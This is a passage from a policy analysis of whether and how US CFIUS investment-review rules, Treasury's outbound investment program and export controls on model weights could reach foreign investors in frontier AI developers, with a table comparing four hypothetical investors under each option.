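Private letters are a poor basis for a filing duty. Just Security explains that Commerce has sent them fairly regularly to companies exporting chips and chipmaking equipment to China. In those cases, the exporter that needs to know the rule receives the letter. In an investment, the buyer also needs to know. The Harvard Law Review notes that Bloomberg published the Anthropic letter on June 16, four days after Commerce sent it. A fund signing on June 14 would have depended on Anthropic to disclose the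 letter. A letter also covers only the company that receives it, so a rival with an equally capable model would have had no critical technology.

### What the America First Investment Policy promised

President Trump's America First Investment Policy, a February 2025 memorandum, comes closer than any other official document to proposing a wider CFIUS rule for AI. The administration said it would seek, in consultation with Congress, to broaden the range of "emerging and foundational" technologies that CFIUS addresses. It also promised to limit foreign adversaries' access to American talent and operations in sensitive technologies, especially AI. And it wanted CFIUS to have more authority over "greenfield" investments, in which a foreign company builds something new instead of buying an existing business.

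It would be hard to widen the range of emerging technologies for CFIUS and leave out AI. But none of this means that weights should be a critical technology or that investors should have to file.

Treasury has done more with the parts of the policy that make investment easier. In February 2026, it asked the public how to improve the Known Investor pilot and streamline reviews (US Treasury Department, *Request for Information Pertaining to the CFIUS Known Investor Program*, 2026). According to CFIUS's report, the government also obtained, for the first time, commitments on investment security in trade agreements with some countries. The assistant secretary's summary of the year's work at the front of that report doesn't mention any new emerging technology.

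The policy also promised tighter limits on American investment in China. Treasury has gone further on this promise, and had to define AI to do so.

### How the outbound rules define AI

Since January 2025, Treasury has restricted some American investments in Chinese companies that work on AI, chips or quantum technology. This "outbound" program is much simpler than CFIUS. The Congressional Research Service's *Regulation of U.S. Outbound Investment to China* explains that Treasury bans some investments and requires notice of others, without reviewing them case by case.

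The current rules sort AI developers by what their systems are for and how much computing power they used in training. Pillsbury lists three ways in which an AI system that isn't covered by the ban can trigger a notification:

- it is designed for military, government-intelligence or mass-surveillance use;
- it is intended for cybersecurity, digital forensics, penetration testing or the control of robots;
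- its training took more than 10^23 operations.

The ban covers systems meant for the most sensitive uses and those trained with more than 10^25 operations, or more than 10^24 if the training data is mostly biological sequences.

The notification threshold is a thousandth of the one in 4E091. By the formula in the AI Diffusion Rule, a model with 10 billion weights reaches it after training on about 1.7 trillion tokens:

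6 × 10^10 × 1.7 × 10^12 ≈ 10^23.

That is a small model by current standards, and a startup could afford to train it. If Treasury copied this number into the CFIUS rules, the rules would cover many companies that nobody would call frontier developers.

Congress put the outbound investment program into law in December 2025, in the Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security (COINS) Act. The act names AI systems as a covered sector and, according to Pillsbury, lets Treasury add technologies that enable military, surveillance or cyber capabilities. So for investment leaving the country, Congress has already given Treasury a list that includes AI and that Treasury can extend, whether or not BIS controls the technology.

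On October 22, 2026, Treasury proposed to drop the computing thresholds. Comments are due by December 7, according to the US Treasury Department's *Outbound Investment Security Program Regulations* (2026). WilmerHale's *Treasury Proposes Major Expansion of Outbound Investment Rules to Restrict US Investments* (2026) explains that the proposal would ban covered investments in Chinese companies that develop any AI system. According to Wiley's *Treasury’s Proposed Outbound Investment Rule Adds Biotech and AI Prohibitions* (2026), the proposal would also extend the program to Russia, Iran, North Korea and Cuba, and Treasury must issue a final rule by March 13, 2027.

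Rhodium Group's *Bessent Takes a Big Swing with Outbound Investment Controls* (2026) attributes the change to the speed of AI progress, which makes it hard to identify advanced models by any single measure. It interprets the new definition as covering anything that runs on a model, including software agents, industrial robots, self-driving vehicles and drones.

That definition would be a bad one to copy directly into the CFIUS rules. The outbound program can define AI broadly because it applies only to companies connected with a few countries. American investors gave Treasury only about 100 notifications in the program's first 21 months, covering both AI and chips. The CFIUS rules apply to companies in the United States, where a definition that includes anything running on a model would cover much of the software industry, as well as carmakers.

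It could work if the filing rule also limited which investors it covered. Congress could, for instance, require a filing whenever an investor from a country covered by the outbound program gets a board seat or technical access at a company that develops AI. Investor D would have to file, but Investor A and Investor C, the Emirati fund, would not unless another rule applied. Whether that result is sensible depends mostly on how worried one is about Gulf funds passing technology to China.

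### A definition written by Congress

Congress could add frontier AI to the CFIUS definition of critical technologies without changing export controls. Developers could then send weights to customers abroad as freely as before, while CFIUS would gain authority to review foreign investments that give the investor access to a developer's technical secrets.

Existing bills and laws offer some wording, but any proposal in Congress to make this particular change has attracted little attention. The *National Critical Capabilities Defense Act* (2023), a failed bill listed in the AGORA database of AI legislation, named AI as a critical sector for reviews of American investment abroad. In the previous US Congress, senators proposed an Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office to oversee "covered frontier" models, a narrower category that might suit CFIUS better than AI in general.

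Changing the definition wouldn't make any filing mandatory by itself, because exporting the weights still wouldn't require a license.

So Congress or Treasury would also have to write a trigger that doesn't depend on licenses. Once Congress had changed the definition, Treasury could probably do this alone, using the same FIRRMA power it used for the 2018 pilot. A new rule could require a filing whenever a foreign investor gets control, a board seat or technical access at a frontier developer, and could exempt investors from allied countries.

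This two-step change would address the problem most directly, since it would let the government decide separately which models to restrict from export and which investors to examine. But it would need a majority in both houses of Congress, while BIS could quickly publish a control on weights without Congress.

### Listing developers as critical infrastructure

Treasury keeps its own list of critical infrastructure for CFIUS purposes, so it could propose adding frontier developers without waiting for BIS. A listed developer would become a TID U.S. business even if it had no users or controlled chips.

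It would close much of the gap in CFIUS's authority. Investor D's technical access would count, because the rules on nonpublic technical information also cover how listed infrastructure is designed and operated. Training methods would probably qualify as part of a listed model's design, although Treasury should say so in the text.

But it wouldn't make a private investor file, and Congress let CFIUS require filings for critical technologies but not for infrastructure. Only funds that meet the foreign-government test would have a new duty to file, and that test probably already applies to developers with popular chatbots.

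Frontier AI may also fit the CFIUS definition of critical infrastructure poorly. Under the rules, infrastructure is critical if its "incapacity or destruction" would have a debilitating effect on national security, which describes a pipeline well. The usual worry about a frontier developer is that somebody will copy its weights, which doesn't stop the original model from working. Treasury would have a better case for treating models as critical infrastructure if hospitals, banks and the military came to depend on a few of them so heavily that a long outage would be a national emergency.

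CFIUS is already scrutinizing data centers closely, according to Chris Pilkerton, the Treasury official who leads the committee (MLex, 2026). However, data centers and model developers are different businesses and often have different owners.

### Lowering the foreign-government thresholds

Treasury set the current 25 and 49 percent thresholds by regulation and could lower them the same way. It has adjusted the rule before. Steptoe's *Proposed CFIUS Rule Would Change and Clarify CFIUS Mandatory Filing Requirements* describes a proposal to clarify how the parties calculate a government's "substantial interest".

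Under FIRRMA, though, a voting interest of less than 10 percent can't be a substantial interest, so the most Treasury could do alone is require a filing from a foreign state's fund that buys 10 percent of a TID U.S. business.

Ten percent of Anthropic would have cost $96.5 billion in May 2026, so the change would mostly affect younger developers. Investor C could no longer avoid filing by cutting its stake from 30 percent to 12. The change would not require a filing from Investor B, which holds 2 percent, or from a private company such as SoftBank, whatever the size of its stake.

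Lowering the 49 percent threshold would affect different investors, those in which a government holds a large minority stake. Some of the companies that build data centers in the Gulf may be among them, but their voting structures are seldom public.

### The four investors under each change

The table assumes that the developer trains a closed frontier model, holds sensitive personal data on Americans and has no other critical technology. It also assumes that none of the investors is an excepted investor. "Outside" means outside CFIUS's authority.

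| Change | A: Japanese company, 3 percent, observer | B: Emirati fund, 2 percent, no rights | C: Emirati fund, 30 percent, board seat | D: Chinese-owned company, 1 percent, technical access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Optional | Outside | Mandatory | Outside |
| Weights need a license everywhere | Mandatory | Outside | Mandatory | Mandatory |
| Weights need a license except for allies | Optional | Outside | Mandatory | Mandatory |
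| Congress changes the definition only | Optional | Outside | Mandatory | Optional |
| Congress changes the definition, and Treasury adds a trigger without licenses | Mandatory | Outside | Mandatory | Mandatory |
| Developers become critical infrastructure | Optional | Outside | Mandatory | Probably optional |
| Government threshold falls to 10 percent | Optional | Outside | Mandatory | Outside |

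The two rows on licenses apply whether BIS writes an ordinary entry or uses section 1758. Investor C must file in every case because the developer holds personal data. Without that data, changing the definition alone would still bring C under the foreign-government test, but lowering the threshold would not, because the developer would not be a TID U.S. business.

Investor D gains most from the lack of a control on weights, and three of the changes would force it to file. Two others would let CFIUS review its investment without requiring a filing. A Chinese investor that expects CFIUS to object has little reason to file voluntarily, so CFIUS would have to find the deal on its own.

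Investor B stays outside in every row, because none of the changes reaches purely passive stakes.

### Would a computing threshold go out of date?

Any control on weights needs a way to tell frontier models from ordinary ones, and a threshold based on training operations is the obvious choice. *Beyond FLOPs* (2026) argues that such thresholds may not last, because new designs get more out of the same computing. If the operations needed for a given level of ability halved every year, a model as good as one trained with 10^26 operations would need only 1.25 × 10^25 three years later, and a control set at 10^26 would not cover it.

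Treasury evidently found this kind of problem serious enough to drop its own thresholds. LawAI, a legal think tank, defends computing thresholds in its comments on California's approach to frontier AI. It considers them imperfect but, because anyone can measure and verify them, preferable for now to thresholds based on the developer. It suggests combining computing thresholds with other criteria, and warns that if nobody updates a law's thresholds, the law may soon stop covering what it was meant to cover.

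The exact threshold matters less for a filing rule than for a ban, because setting it slightly too low means some companies send CFIUS a five-page form they could have skipped. That argues for setting it low and requiring an annual update. Performance tests could catch efficient models that fall below the threshold. But developers often raise money before training a model, when they know how much computing power they plan to buy but may not know how the model will score.

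### Would the rule catch ordinary software companies?

According to MLex, Pilkerton, the head of CFIUS, told a conference in June 2026 that AI is difficult to treat as a separate technology because it is going into almost every product. The founders of a scheduling app, for example, would probably also struggle to tell whether their product counts as AI.

Overreach is a much smaller problem for a rule about frontier developers. A control on model weights wouldn't cover a company that rents access to somebody else's model, since that company trains nothing and holds no weights. A company that adapts a published model to answer customers' emails would fall below any reasonable computing threshold. Nearly all the overreach comes from definitions based on what a product does or whether it contains AI, like Treasury's new one and, to a lesser extent, the British list.

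A narrow rule would miss a ten-person company with an unusually good hacking model. The current outbound rules address this by combining a threshold with a short list of uses. CFIUS could do the same, though some harmless security companies would then have to file.

### Are the weights already public?

The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that Chinese models with published weights are already widely used across the American economy, partly because they perform near the frontier. Foreign investors can download these models for free, so it may seem odd to require a government filing before they can join the board of a company whose model is slightly better.

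This objection is mostly right for a developer that publishes all its best weights. Khawam (2026) notes in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers lose control of weights once they publish them, so export controls have to work at other points. BIS had accepted much of this in the exclusions it wrote into 4E091.

The argument is weaker for closed developers. The House committee also found that much of China's apparent progress depends on capabilities extracted from American models. If so, the closed models must still have capabilities worth taking. An investor may also be able to learn things that no download includes, such as the developer's training methods, what it plans to build next, and its security weaknesses. Open weights therefore reduce the value of stealing a finished model much more than they reduce the value of an investor's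 access to the company.

### Would mandatory filing drive investors away?

The direct cost of filing is low even for a startup. If CFIUS asks for a notice, a foreign fund investing $10 million would pay a fee of $7,500, or 0.075 percent of the investment, plus legal fees.

Delay is a more serious problem. In 2025 CFIUS cleared 67 percent of transactions in the 30-day assessment of a declaration or the first 45-day review of a notice, not counting days when government shutdowns stopped the clock. A startup with four months of cash left may prefer an American investor who can pay next week, even at a lower price. Some foreign investors probably stay away too, because they can't know in advance whether their deal will be among the third or so that take longer.

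The best evidence would come from the 2018 reform. A good study would compare foreign funding of startups that made critical technologies with funding of similar startups that didn't, before and after the pilot began that November. It would have to separate the effect of the filing duty from the effects of the trade war with China, which started the same year, and the pandemic 16 months later. It would also need data on board seats, because total funding might hardly change if foreign investors switched to passive shares and gave up their influence and access to technical information. A founder who wanted an experienced foreign investor on the board would see that switch as a loss, though it would often be what the government intended.

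The effect would also depend on which investors the rule covers. A filing requirement limited to investors from China and a few other countries would affect little foreign investment, because frontier developers' known foreign backers come mostly from Japan, Singapore and the Gulf. A worldwide requirement would apply to any of these backers that wanted a board seat, but not to those that wanted only passive shares.
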